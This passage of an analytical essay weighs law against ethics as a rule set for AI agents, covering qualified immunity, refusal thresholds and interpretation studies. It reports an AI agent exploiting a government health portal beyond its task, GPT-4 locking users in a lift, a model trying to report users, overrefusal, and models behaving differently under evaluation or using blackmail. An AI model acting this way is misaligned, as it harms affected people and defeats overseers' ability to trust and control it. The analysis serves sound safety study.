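If courts applied *Zorn* strictly, even the AI warden's case might not be clear. The majority said that courts generally need an earlier case in which an official in similar circumstances "was held to have violated" the Constitution. But in *Estelle* the Court did not find that anyone had violated the rights of the prisoner, J. W. Gamble. It rejected his claim against the prison's medical director and sent back his claims against two other officials. Its remark about interfering with prescribed treatment was arguably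 dictum, so an agent told to look for one matching holding might not find it there. A court could still deny the warden immunity by relying on later decisions or by calling the violation obvious, as in *Taylor*.

Judge Don Willett, in a passage that Techdirt quotes, complained that immunity protects officials as long as they are "the **first** to behave badly". Under a strict test of factual similarity, an AI agent would nearly always be the first, because AI agents do things that no earlier defendant has done.

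### Clear under which law?

*Jessop* is often cited as the doctrine's most absurd result. Police in Fresno, California, searched three properties in an investigation of illegal gambling machines and recorded seizing about $50,000. The owners said officers had taken $151,380 in cash and $125,000 in rare coins, and had kept the difference. The appeals court granted immunity because it was not clearly established that stealing property seized under a warrant violates the Constitution's ban on unreasonable seizures, although it said the officers should have known theft was morally wrong.

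Any California police officer would have known that theft was a crime, and the court did not decide otherwise, because the owners' federal claims depended on the Constitution rather than on California's criminal law. Law360's *Justices Pass On Fatal Drunk-Driving Qualified Immunity Case* reports a similar case, in which the Supreme Court declined to review a grant of immunity to an off-duty Alabama deputy accused of killing a passenger while driving drunk, which would also plainly be a crime.

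A developer can avoid this problem by having the agent consider every law that applies to an act, not just the one someone might later sue under. An agent asked to leave some of the seized coins off the inventory would then refuse, because theft law clearly prohibits it. *Jessop* is therefore a reason not to copy immunity doctrine, but it is weak evidence against clear-violation standards in general.

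### What the statistics measure

In *How Qualified Immunity Fails* (2017), Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, examined 1,183 civil rights lawsuits against police and other law enforcement defendants in five federal districts. Defendants could have raised qualified immunity in 979 of these cases, and courts dismissed only 38 of those (3.9%) on that ground.

Officials do much better on appeal. In *Unaccountable* (2024), the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against qualified immunity, studied more than 5,000 federal appeals from 2010 to 2020 and found that officials won well over half. Fewer than a quarter of the appeals involved the familiar accusation that police used excessive force, and nearly a fifth concerned freedom of speech and related rights.

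The two results are compatible. Most lawsuits settle or fail for other reasons, so few reach an appeal about immunity, and officials can appeal at once when a trial judge denies it. Neither study measures how often the law was clear. Schwartz's low figure leaves out people who never sued because a lawyer expected them to lose, so it could mislead a developer into thinking that courts seldom find the law unclear.

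In *Qualified Immunity's Boldest Lie* (2021), Schwartz later examined the policies and training materials of California police agencies to check whether officers know the precedents that are supposed to guide them. Officers learned general principles about force, but hardly anything about the facts of the appeals decisions that clearly establish the law. In *Zorn*, however, the majority described the test as whether officers could have read the precedent beforehand and known that it prohibited what they did. An AI agent could do this reading, so in that respect the test suits it better than police officers.

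The doctrine can also keep the law unclear. From 2001, judges had to decide whether an official had violated the Constitution before considering whether the law was clearly established. *Pearson v. Callahan* (2009) made the first step optional. A court can now rule that the law was unclear without deciding the constitutional question, as the *Jessop* court did, so the next officer accused of the same conduct can raise the same defense. Willett compared the result to *Catch-22*, since plaintiffs need precedents that courts are producing less often. In a 2015 study of more than 800 appeals decisions, Aaron Nielson and Christopher Walker found that circuits differed in how often they still answered the constitutional question.

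In *Smith*, the appeals court did answer the constitutional question. The officers were not held liable, but a guard who does the same thing in that circuit today should be. A private AI agent would have more rulings like this to rely on, because a repair shop has no qualified immunity, so a court that hears the laptop case has to decide who wins. Agents that do officials' work would depend on the area of law where judges are most free to leave questions open.

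### An excuse after the act, a rule before it

Immunity law is difficult to use as a guide for an agent mainly because immunity protects an official from paying damages without making the act legal. A court may still order the official to stop, and prosecutors may still bring charges. The Wisconsin officers were immune even though they had violated the Constitution. If a developer turned the same test into a rule of conduct, it would permit an agent running the prison to lock the next prisoner in a freezing cell, as long as no court had ruled on a similar one.

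The reasons for excusing officials also apply poorly to AI agents. An officer has to act within seconds and may fear for his savings, although O'Keefe and colleagues note that governments nearly always pay on behalf of police. An AI agent has no savings, and it can usually stop to check the law or ask a question. Liability could still produce something like official timidity, because a developer who fears it might build an agent that refuses too much. Lawfare calls this "overrefusal" and warns that it makes a system less useful without making anyone safer.

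Suppose a developer tells an agent to refuse only clearly illegal acts, and defines "clear" as at least a 90% chance that an act is illegal. The agent will then carry out an act it thinks is 60% likely to be illegal. Of 1,000 requests, it might give 900 a 1% chance of being illegal, 80 a 60% chance and 20 a 95% chance. If those estimates are accurate, about 76 of the requested acts are illegal. The table compares two thresholds for refusing.

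| Agent refuses when the chance of illegality is at least | Illegal acts refused | Lawful acts refused | Illegal acts carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19 | 1 | 57 |
| 50% | 67 | 33 | 9 |

Lowering the threshold to 50% prevents 48 more illegal acts, at the price of refusing 32 more lawful ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the chance that an act is illegal, *H* the harm if the agent carries out an illegal act, and *B* the benefit lost if it refuses a lawful one. Carrying out the act has an expected cost of *pH*, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*. The agent should therefore refuse when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as

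*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

A 90% threshold is right only if refusing a lawful act (*B*) is nine times as bad as carrying out an illegal one (*H*). That might be true when a trivial regulation gets in the way of urgent work. For the prisoner's medicine, however, carrying out the illegal act is the worse mistake. If wrongly withholding the medicine is 99 times as bad as wrongly continuing it, the agent should refuse to withhold it whenever the risk of illegality is above 1%.

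Sometimes both kinds of error can do serious harm. Lawfare's example is an autonomous weapon, which may kill civilians if it is too permissive and endanger the soldiers relying on it if it wrongly refuses a lawful target. The formula then gives a threshold near the middle of the range, and any error in the agent's estimate of *p* can lead to deaths.

The formula treats illegality as something to weigh against benefits, so it has the same weakness as the middle branch of O'Keefe's pseudocode. A user with a large enough *B* could make almost any act acceptable. To prevent this, a developer could prohibit clearly illegal acts absolutely and apply the formula only to other acts, counting harm to other people in *H* as well as the user's legal bills.

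### Other ways to handle legal doubt

Criminal law also requires that people have fair warning of what is forbidden. In *United States v. Lanier* (1997), prosecutors charged a Tennessee judge with violating the constitutional rights of women he had sexually assaulted in his chambers. An appeals court threw out his convictions because no Supreme Court decision had applied the right in similar circumstances. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement and treated qualified immunity as the civil version of the same fair-warning test. It quoted an earlier judge's remark that nobody had ever sued welfare officials for selling foster children into slavery, although such officials would plainly not be immune. The most obvious wrongs may have no precedent because hardly anyone commits them, so an agent that considers the law clear only when there is a close precedent will fail to recognize them.

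Military law uses a standard that depends even less on precedent. Soldiers must normally presume that orders are lawful, but they cannot rely on an order as a defence if it was manifestly unlawful. American courts-martial ask whether a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known the order was illegal. In 1956, Israeli border police killed dozens of Arab villagers who were returning home after curfew. In a ruling on the killings, an Israeli military court wrote that a manifestly unlawful order has a black flag flying over it.

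This standard is closer to what an AI agent needs, since a soldier has to apply it before firing. But the bar for refusing is high because armies depend on obedience and a soldier who refuses a lawful order commits an offence. A repair shop does not need such discipline, and its agent can safely refuse more often. The comparison is better for agents that carry out government orders, although they cannot be court-martialled for refusing and so have less reason than soldiers to presume that an order is lawful.

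American tax advisers use several levels of confidence rather than a single threshold. The percentages below are rough conventions, except that the regulations define "more likely than not" as above 50%. The last column shows the corresponding chance that an act is illegal.

| Level of tax advice | Chance that the taxpayer's position is right | Equivalent chance that an act is illegal |
|---|---|---|
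| Reasonable basis | About 20% | About 80% |
| Substantial authority | About 40% | About 60% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% | Below 50% |
| "Should" opinion | About 75% | About 25% |
| "Will" opinion | About 95% | About 5% |

To avoid a penalty, a person who prepares a tax return generally needs substantial authority for a position. A reasonable basis is enough if the return discloses the position to the tax authority, while tax shelters must meet the "more likely than not" standard. An act with a 60% chance of being illegal is about as doubtful as the weakest position a preparer can take without disclosure. An agent that refused only acts with at least a 90% chance of being illegal would carry out acts with just an 11% chance of being lawful. A tax preparer who took a position that weak could face a penalty even after disclosing it.

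The tax system is a useful model because it requires more confidence when the risk of abuse is higher, and because disclosure lets someone else check a doubtful choice. A developer could likewise let an agent take a moderate legal risk only after telling the user, or the person who might be harmed, that the law is uncertain. However, a taxpayer who turns out to be wrong can repay the money with interest, whereas nobody can restore the prisoner's eyesight.

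According to Lawfare, participants in a 2025 workshop hosted by the Institute for Law & AI discussed reasonableness as another standard, since courts already use it throughout the law. One study they considered found that language models judge carelessness much as jurors do. Both give more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness. That is encouraging if agents should judge as jurors do, but it might lead an agent to copy a trade's careless practices, as in the case of the tugs without radios. Mihailis Diamantis has proposed calling an AI system unreasonable if it causes injury more often than people and AI systems doing the same activity do overall. This could help a court judge a system's record, but an agent cannot use an injury rate to decide whether a particular act is lawful.

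### The Medicare portal breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was carrying out a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), drawing on the company's notice to the government, explains that the agent made the server run instructions sent through a public reporting page, without using a private account or password. It reached four government systems.

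Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence for a person to intentionally access restricted data while knowing they have no authority to do so. Data is restricted if an access control system limits who can reach it. Whether the agent's act was a clear violation depends on how one describes it. Almost any lawyer would say that a person may not exploit a flaw to run commands on a government server and open non-public files. But if the act is described as an AI agent sending instructions through a public page that asks for no password, there is no close precedent. Under a test as demanding as the one in *Zorn*, the agent could have gone ahead.

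The first description is better for an agent. A flaw in a public page is not permission to use it, and a human researcher who knowingly did the same would very probably be breaking the law. It is harder to say whether anyone at OpenAI committed a crime, since the offence depends on what a person intended and knew. That question matters for punishment, but a law-following agent does not need to answer it, because the agent is supposed to refuse what would be illegal for a human in its place.

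Nothing was wrong with the research task itself, so an agent that checked only whether its assignment was legal, and then pursued it by any available method, would have passed its own test. To prevent the breach, the agent would have had to apply the standard again when it moved from requesting statistics to exploiting the server.

The aftermath also shows why a remedy after the act is a poor substitute for a rule set in advance, since victims cannot sue over a breach that nobody has noticed. OpenAI said that it discovered the activity in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs. Bot Mutiny reports that the company told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show further delays within the government.

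With a lower threshold, the agent would not have needed to decide whether the page counted as restricted. If unlawfully entering a government server is four times as bad as wrongly holding up a research project, the agent should stop whenever the chance of illegality is above 20%. It could have reported the flaw and asked the agency for the files. That would probably have delayed the project and, if the agency refused, left it without some data.

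## Comparing law with ethics as a specification for AI

A developer could have prevented the Medicare breach by getting its agent never to enter a computer system without the owner's consent. Most people would call that an ethical rule, and nobody needs Australia's Criminal Code to apply it. If developers can write good rules of this kind, they can use them where case law gives no answer. But ethical rules are also general and written in ordinary language, so they may be no more precise than the holding of a case.

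### The case for law

O'Keefe and colleagues compare three kinds of alignment. An intent-aligned agent does what its user wants, even if the user wants to commit a crime. A value-aligned agent also observes ethical limits, which its developer usually chooses. A law-aligned agent takes its limits from the law. O'Keefe and colleagues think developers need intent alignment in any case, and they prefer to supplement it mainly with legal limits rather than ethical ones.

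One reason to prefer law to ethics as a specification is legitimacy. In early 2024, Google's image generator Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943, and refused to draw white couples while drawing couples of other races. Google had been trying to make its pictures more varied, but many critics thought the results reflected its staff's politics. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a few employees of a few companies should not settle such questions for everyone. They say that in a republic, law has more legitimacy than any other single source of values, partly because a bill has to pass several elected bodies.

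That argument supports statutes better than case law, because no legislature voted for judge-made rules like the one in *MacPherson*. Their legitimacy has to come from elsewhere, such as the judges' duty to hear both sides and publish reasons, and the legislature's power to replace a rule it dislikes.

O'Keefe and colleagues also list procedural advantages of law over ethics. Law has agreed sources and courts, its wording tends to be clearer than that of ethical maxims, and judging whether a legal argument is sound is easier and less controversial.

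They do not want law to be an agent's only limit, and they accept that agents may also reason about morality. In practice, developers have mixed law and morality. According to Kolt and colleagues, OpenAI's 2025 model specification required its models to comply with applicable laws, while Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

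### Precision and procedure

The claims about sources, wording and arguments concern precision, meaning how often a competent reader can work out the answer in advance. The claim about courts concerns procedure, meaning whether a disagreement ever ends. Indeterminacy weakens the claims about precision much more than the claim about procedure. If the bicycle case supports two rules, everyone can agree that it is a source of law and still not know whether the agent may book the courier. But even if the strong indeterminacy thesis were true and the law left both outcomes open in the laptop case, a court could still decide it, and the loser would have to pay.

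Law is sometimes clearly more precise than ethics. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 played a lift operator. Its instructions were the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, which forbid a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. During a lockdown for a deadly virus, a couple who seemed unaware of it asked to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the lift to keep them safe, and released them only after hearing that some time had passed. A human operator who did this would very probably be liable for false imprisonment, because a private person has no general power to enforce a lockdown. Courts have weighed liberty against safety in many such cases, whereas Asimov's laws leave that judgment to the reader.

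Legal wording can also be precise only for readers who know how the law defines its terms. In California, bumblebees can count as fish, because a wildlife statute defines fish to include invertebrates. An agent that read "fish" in its everyday sense would get a settled question wrong.

Courts can settle disputes, but they usually rule after the event and leave many conflicts unresolved. A developer that has written down its ethical principles also has some way to end disputes about them. If two engineers disagree about whether a principle allows a particular response, the company can amend its specification that afternoon, whereas a similar question would take years to reach a state's highest court.

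But the company would then be judging its own product. A court is independent of both sides, has to listen to them and can order the company to pay. This independence is the real procedural advantage of law, and law has it even if case law is much less precise than its advocates hope.

### How much interpreters disagree about ethical principles

He et al. measured how precise ethical principles are in practice. They rewrote 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution as rules for a chatbot's responses. Five open-source language models then judged whether responses in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, one about recognizing a right to equality and one about desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85% of the conversations.

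Some of these disagreements probably had little to do with ethics. Another rule requires responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery. If the chatbot gives a soup recipe, a literal reader could say that the recipe breaks the rule because it does not oppose torture, while a reader who considers the rule's purpose would say there was nothing to oppose. As He and colleagues point out, Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles, includes no explicit check on whether a principle applies to the situation.

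The rules on equality and torture both come from the part of the constitution based on the Universal Declaration. They were still imprecise despite this legal source, because the models had the words without the courts and precedents that would give them a settled meaning.

He and colleagues then tried two remedies that lawyers use. The first was to have all five models use the same method of interpretation. They tested twelve methods, adapted from those that courts apply to statutes, such as reading a rule narrowly by its words or broadly by its purpose. The tests covered 5,000 conversations and the five rules that had divided the models most. For each rule, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no instructions about method. Many methods reduced disagreement over a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's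 benefit.

Fixing one method of interpretation makes models agree, but the choice of method also affects the outcome, because narrow and broad readings sometimes lead to opposite verdicts on the same response. Judges disagree about which method is right, so a developer who borrows one from law is taking a side in that dispute.

The other remedy was to rewrite the rules. Here a single model read each rule in all twelve ways, to imitate twelve interpreters, while another model proposed new wordings. He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy. If a share *p* of the interpreters say that a response complies and the rest say that it does not, the entropy is

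*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

Entropy is 0 when all the interpreters agree and 1 when they split evenly. One dissenter among twelve gives about 0.41. The table shortens the rules and gives the average entropy over the 5,000 conversations.

| Original rule | Revised rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and slavery | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
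| Respect everyone's privacy, property and similar rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

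For the rule on overall threats, the drop is like going from one dissenter in every conversation to one in about every twelve conversations.

The first three revisions replace a duty to support something with a duty not to violate it, so the soup recipe now complies under any interpretation. Most of the seven reviewers saw no substantial change in meaning. But the revisions no longer require the chatbot to speak up against slavery, which a developer might have wanted. The common law gains some of its precision in the same way. It generally forbids people to injure a stranger but does not require them to rescue one, so courts do not have to decide how much help is enough.

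The last two revisions are less convincing. To a human reader, "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks" is about as vague as the original. The low scores may show only that this one model reads the new wording the same way whichever method it is told to use. The rewriting process also chose wordings using that model's judgments, so a test with other models might find more disagreement. He and colleagues accept that consistent judgments may still differ from what a rule's author intended.

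*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight et al., 2025) reports a deliberate search for hard cases. Language models wrote requests that each set two values against each other, drawn from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to more than 300,000 of these requests. Another model scored each response from 0, for strongly opposing a value, to 6, for strongly favouring it. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000.

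Comparing models against a single specification is more useful than comparing different companies' models, which unsurprisingly differ because the companies wanted different things. Zhang and colleagues asked three models to judge whether responses from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published specification. The judges found that all five had failed to comply clearly in 0.7% of requests where their responses were similar, and in 9.7% where they diverged most. On inspection, some of these requests exposed principles that contradicted each other.

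The three judges also disagreed with one another, although each had the full specification. Any two of them agreed about 70% of the time, and their kappa was 0.42 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). These figures imply that judges who guessed at random, but gave each answer as often as these judges did, would have agreed about 48% of the time, so even with the specification the judges got less than halfway from chance to full agreement.

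Comparing that 70% with the low dissent rates of appeals courts doesn't show that law is more precise, because the requests were selected for conflict and appeals judges talk to one another before they vote. Legal and ethical questions also tend to differ. One request in the study was for an exciting story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral at the end. A lawyer in most democracies would say at once that writing the story is legal. That answer is precise because the law leaves the choice to the writer, but the developer still has to decide whether its chatbot should write the story.

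A fairer comparison would test law and ethics on the same task. Using one random sample of everyday requests, lawyers could independently judge whether an agent's proposed act is illegal, other people could judge whether it is seriously wrong, and researchers could compare how often the members of each group agree with one another. Neither He and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues asked a legal question, so their results show that written principles leave a lot open, but not that law would leave less open. Detailed rules can also be clear without being law, since people applying written policies in the refund experiments almost always agreed.

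### Objections that do not depend on indeterminacy

Even if case law were as precise as its advocates hope, it is unclear why an AI should be aligned to it rather than directly to what people want. A system would need a good grasp of ordinary language and human purposes to apply case law, and with that grasp it could also work out what people want. People also write far more about their wishes than judges write about the law, so the system would have more to learn from. Many people also find it easier to tell when they are acting against a friend's wishes than when they are breaking a regulation.

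Models now read ordinary language, so the formality of law gives it less of an advantage over ethics. This is a strong objection to the idea that law is easier for a machine to learn. The ranking of courts still helps, though, because ethics has no similar ranking that an agent could use to choose between two sincere moral opinions.

But understanding what people want doesn't settle whose wishes should prevail. The repair shop's agent may know that the owner wants to avoid a phone call and that the customer would want to be asked. Following the owner's wishes is intent alignment, which is the problem legal limits are supposed to address. Law divides rights between people whose wishes conflict, and understanding those wishes better doesn't replace that.

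Another objection is that the law leaves out much of what matters. Kolt and colleagues accept that it expresses only a small part of a community's values. In tests Anthropic described, Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users to the authorities for conduct that seemed "egregiously immoral". The law often neither requires nor forbids a private assistant to do this, so a developer needs some other rule. Such gaps are a good reason to add ethical limits, but they don't justify removing the legal ones.

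The argument from resistibility is more troubling because it suggests that reliable obedience could do harm. Kolt and colleagues take the term from the philosopher Seth Lazar, one of their co-authors. People can break a law and face the consequences, and sometimes they should, as in justified civil disobedience. Legislatures also write many laws expecting officials to enforce them only partially. A self-driving car that never exceeded the speed limit, even with a badly injured passenger, would follow the law more strictly than most lawmakers want. The law excuses some violations in emergencies like this, but such excuses don't cover disobeying an unjust statute.

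Kolt and colleagues say that a robustly aligned system must refuse to comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are less sure about cases such as a lawful tax that harms a minority with little political power. A system that chose for itself which laws to obey could damage the rule of law, but one that obeyed every law could be used to oppress people.

A developer can reduce this conflict by treating law as a limit on what the agent does rather than a list of tasks it must perform. The agent may then decline to help an official apply a cruel but valid law, but it may not forge papers or sabotage a database to obstruct it. This doesn't resolve cases in which the law requires the agent to act, such as a duty to hand over a dissident's messages. Kolt and colleagues mention international human rights as a possible test. These rights have wide support, but experiments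 by He and colleagues suggest that models would need much more than their bare wording.

In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) doubts that choosing law would solve the technical problem. The paper accepts that a legal system could impose duties on AI agents without making them legal persons, as Spain already does with some investment funds. But it warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law while developers test it and breaks it when supervision weakens. It cites experiments in which models changed their behaviour when they recognized an evaluation, and others in which agents used blackmail or ignored explicit prohibitions.

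The same failure would defeat an ethical specification, so it is not a reason to prefer ethics, but it does undermine any claim that training an AI to follow law is easier. Hernandez Delgado recommends monitoring agents after release and using a benchmark that checks whether an agent's compliance changes with its circumstances. The settled core of law would be useful for such a benchmark because researchers need questions with undisputed answers.

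Hernandez Delgado also argues that law cannot replace values, because an agent must follow either its letter or its spirit. An agent that follows the letter will look for the nearest loophole, while following the spirit requires working out the purpose behind each rule. At that point, Hernandez Delgado writes, the task "collapses back into value alignment".

Interpreting a law does not always require an agent to make its own moral judgments. To understand why a town bans vehicles from its park, an agent has to know that people value quiet, but it does not have to decide whether quiet matters more than a child's enjoyment of an electric car. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that law-following agents will need at least this descriptive kind of ethical reasoning. A case like *McLoughlin* also requires moral judgment, if Dworkin is right that a judge must choose the morally better of two principles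 that both fit the precedents.

### A case law for ethics

Some researchers want to make ethical principles more specific by collecting decided cases. Caputo compares the principles used in Constitutional AI to those in Dworkin's theory and says both leave too much to the reader. When Anthropic researchers trained a model on little more than the instruction to do what is good for humanity, it behaved fairly well, but they warned that its interpretation of the phrase would depend on the culture and era reflected in its training data.

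Caputo describes a University of Washington project, funded by OpenAI, that would supply the cases. He began working with the team after writing the first version of his paper. The researchers started with real questions, including some from a legal advice forum on Reddit, and several possible AI responses. Experts discussed which response was best and what facts would change their minds. In a question about a mobile game company's legal strategy, for example, it could matter whether many of the players were children. A language model then wrote variations that changed such facts, and members of the public judged the responses. When Caputo wrote, nobody had used the collection to train a model. He also cites *Case Law Grounding*, by Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang, which uses precedents to guide decisions by both people and AI systems.

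Researchers can vary the facts of a case to test which ones are material, which courts cannot do. The House of Lords had to decide *Donoghue* on the facts it received, and later lawyers could only argue about whether it mattered that the bottle was opaque. A researcher can make the bottle clear and ask people again. If the answer changes, the opacity is material, at least for the people who answered. Goodhart had to infer which facts were material from what judges wrote.

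This narrows the leeways of precedent but does not remove them. Suppose people object to a game's sales tactics when the players are 12 or 17, but not when they are 30. The next request concerns a game for adults, many of whom are addicted to gambling. The earlier cases support both a rule about children and a wider rule about anyone who is easy to exploit, but only the wider rule covers this game. Caputo concedes the problem, citing the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's point that any two cases are similar and different in infinitely many ways. The method can identify the similarities that matter only by asking experts to list them.

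Testing every combination is also impractical, because four facts with five versions each produce 625 cases, and ten such facts produce nearly ten million.

Caputo would rather have the public decide which differences are important than leave that to experts. His paper *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) outlines one way to do this. When someone supports a principle such as fairness, a language model writes examples of how it might apply, and the person marks the ones that match what they meant. People who support different principles may still mark the same examples. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, and thinks it helps people with conflicting values live under one legal system.

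People can reach such agreements more easily than they can extend them to new cases. One participant may want to restrict the game's sales tactics because children cannot properly consent, and another because parents should control what their children spend. They agree about the 12-year-olds, but only the first participant's reason might also justify protecting the gambling addicts. A collection of outcomes without reasons would help later readers as little as the one-sentence judgment in *Raffles v Wichelhaus*. If the collection included the reasons too, much of the disagreement would return.

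Caputo admits other gaps in the proposal, which he had not tested. The examples a model writes may stay close to a word's ordinary meaning and miss the doubtful cases, where guidance is most useful. Someone would also have to decide which decisions bind later ones and what happens when two conflict, as courts do through their hierarchy. The refund experiments are another reason for caution, because giving two of the strongest models similar, correctly decided cases made them less accurate.

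An ethical case law would therefore leave leeway, as the common law does, but with far fewer decisions to limit it. Its great advantage is that a developer could ask a panel about the laptop tomorrow and give the shop's agent an answer before it books the courier. A court will not normally rule in advance. But the panel's answer would not bind a judge, so the customer could still sue the shop and win.
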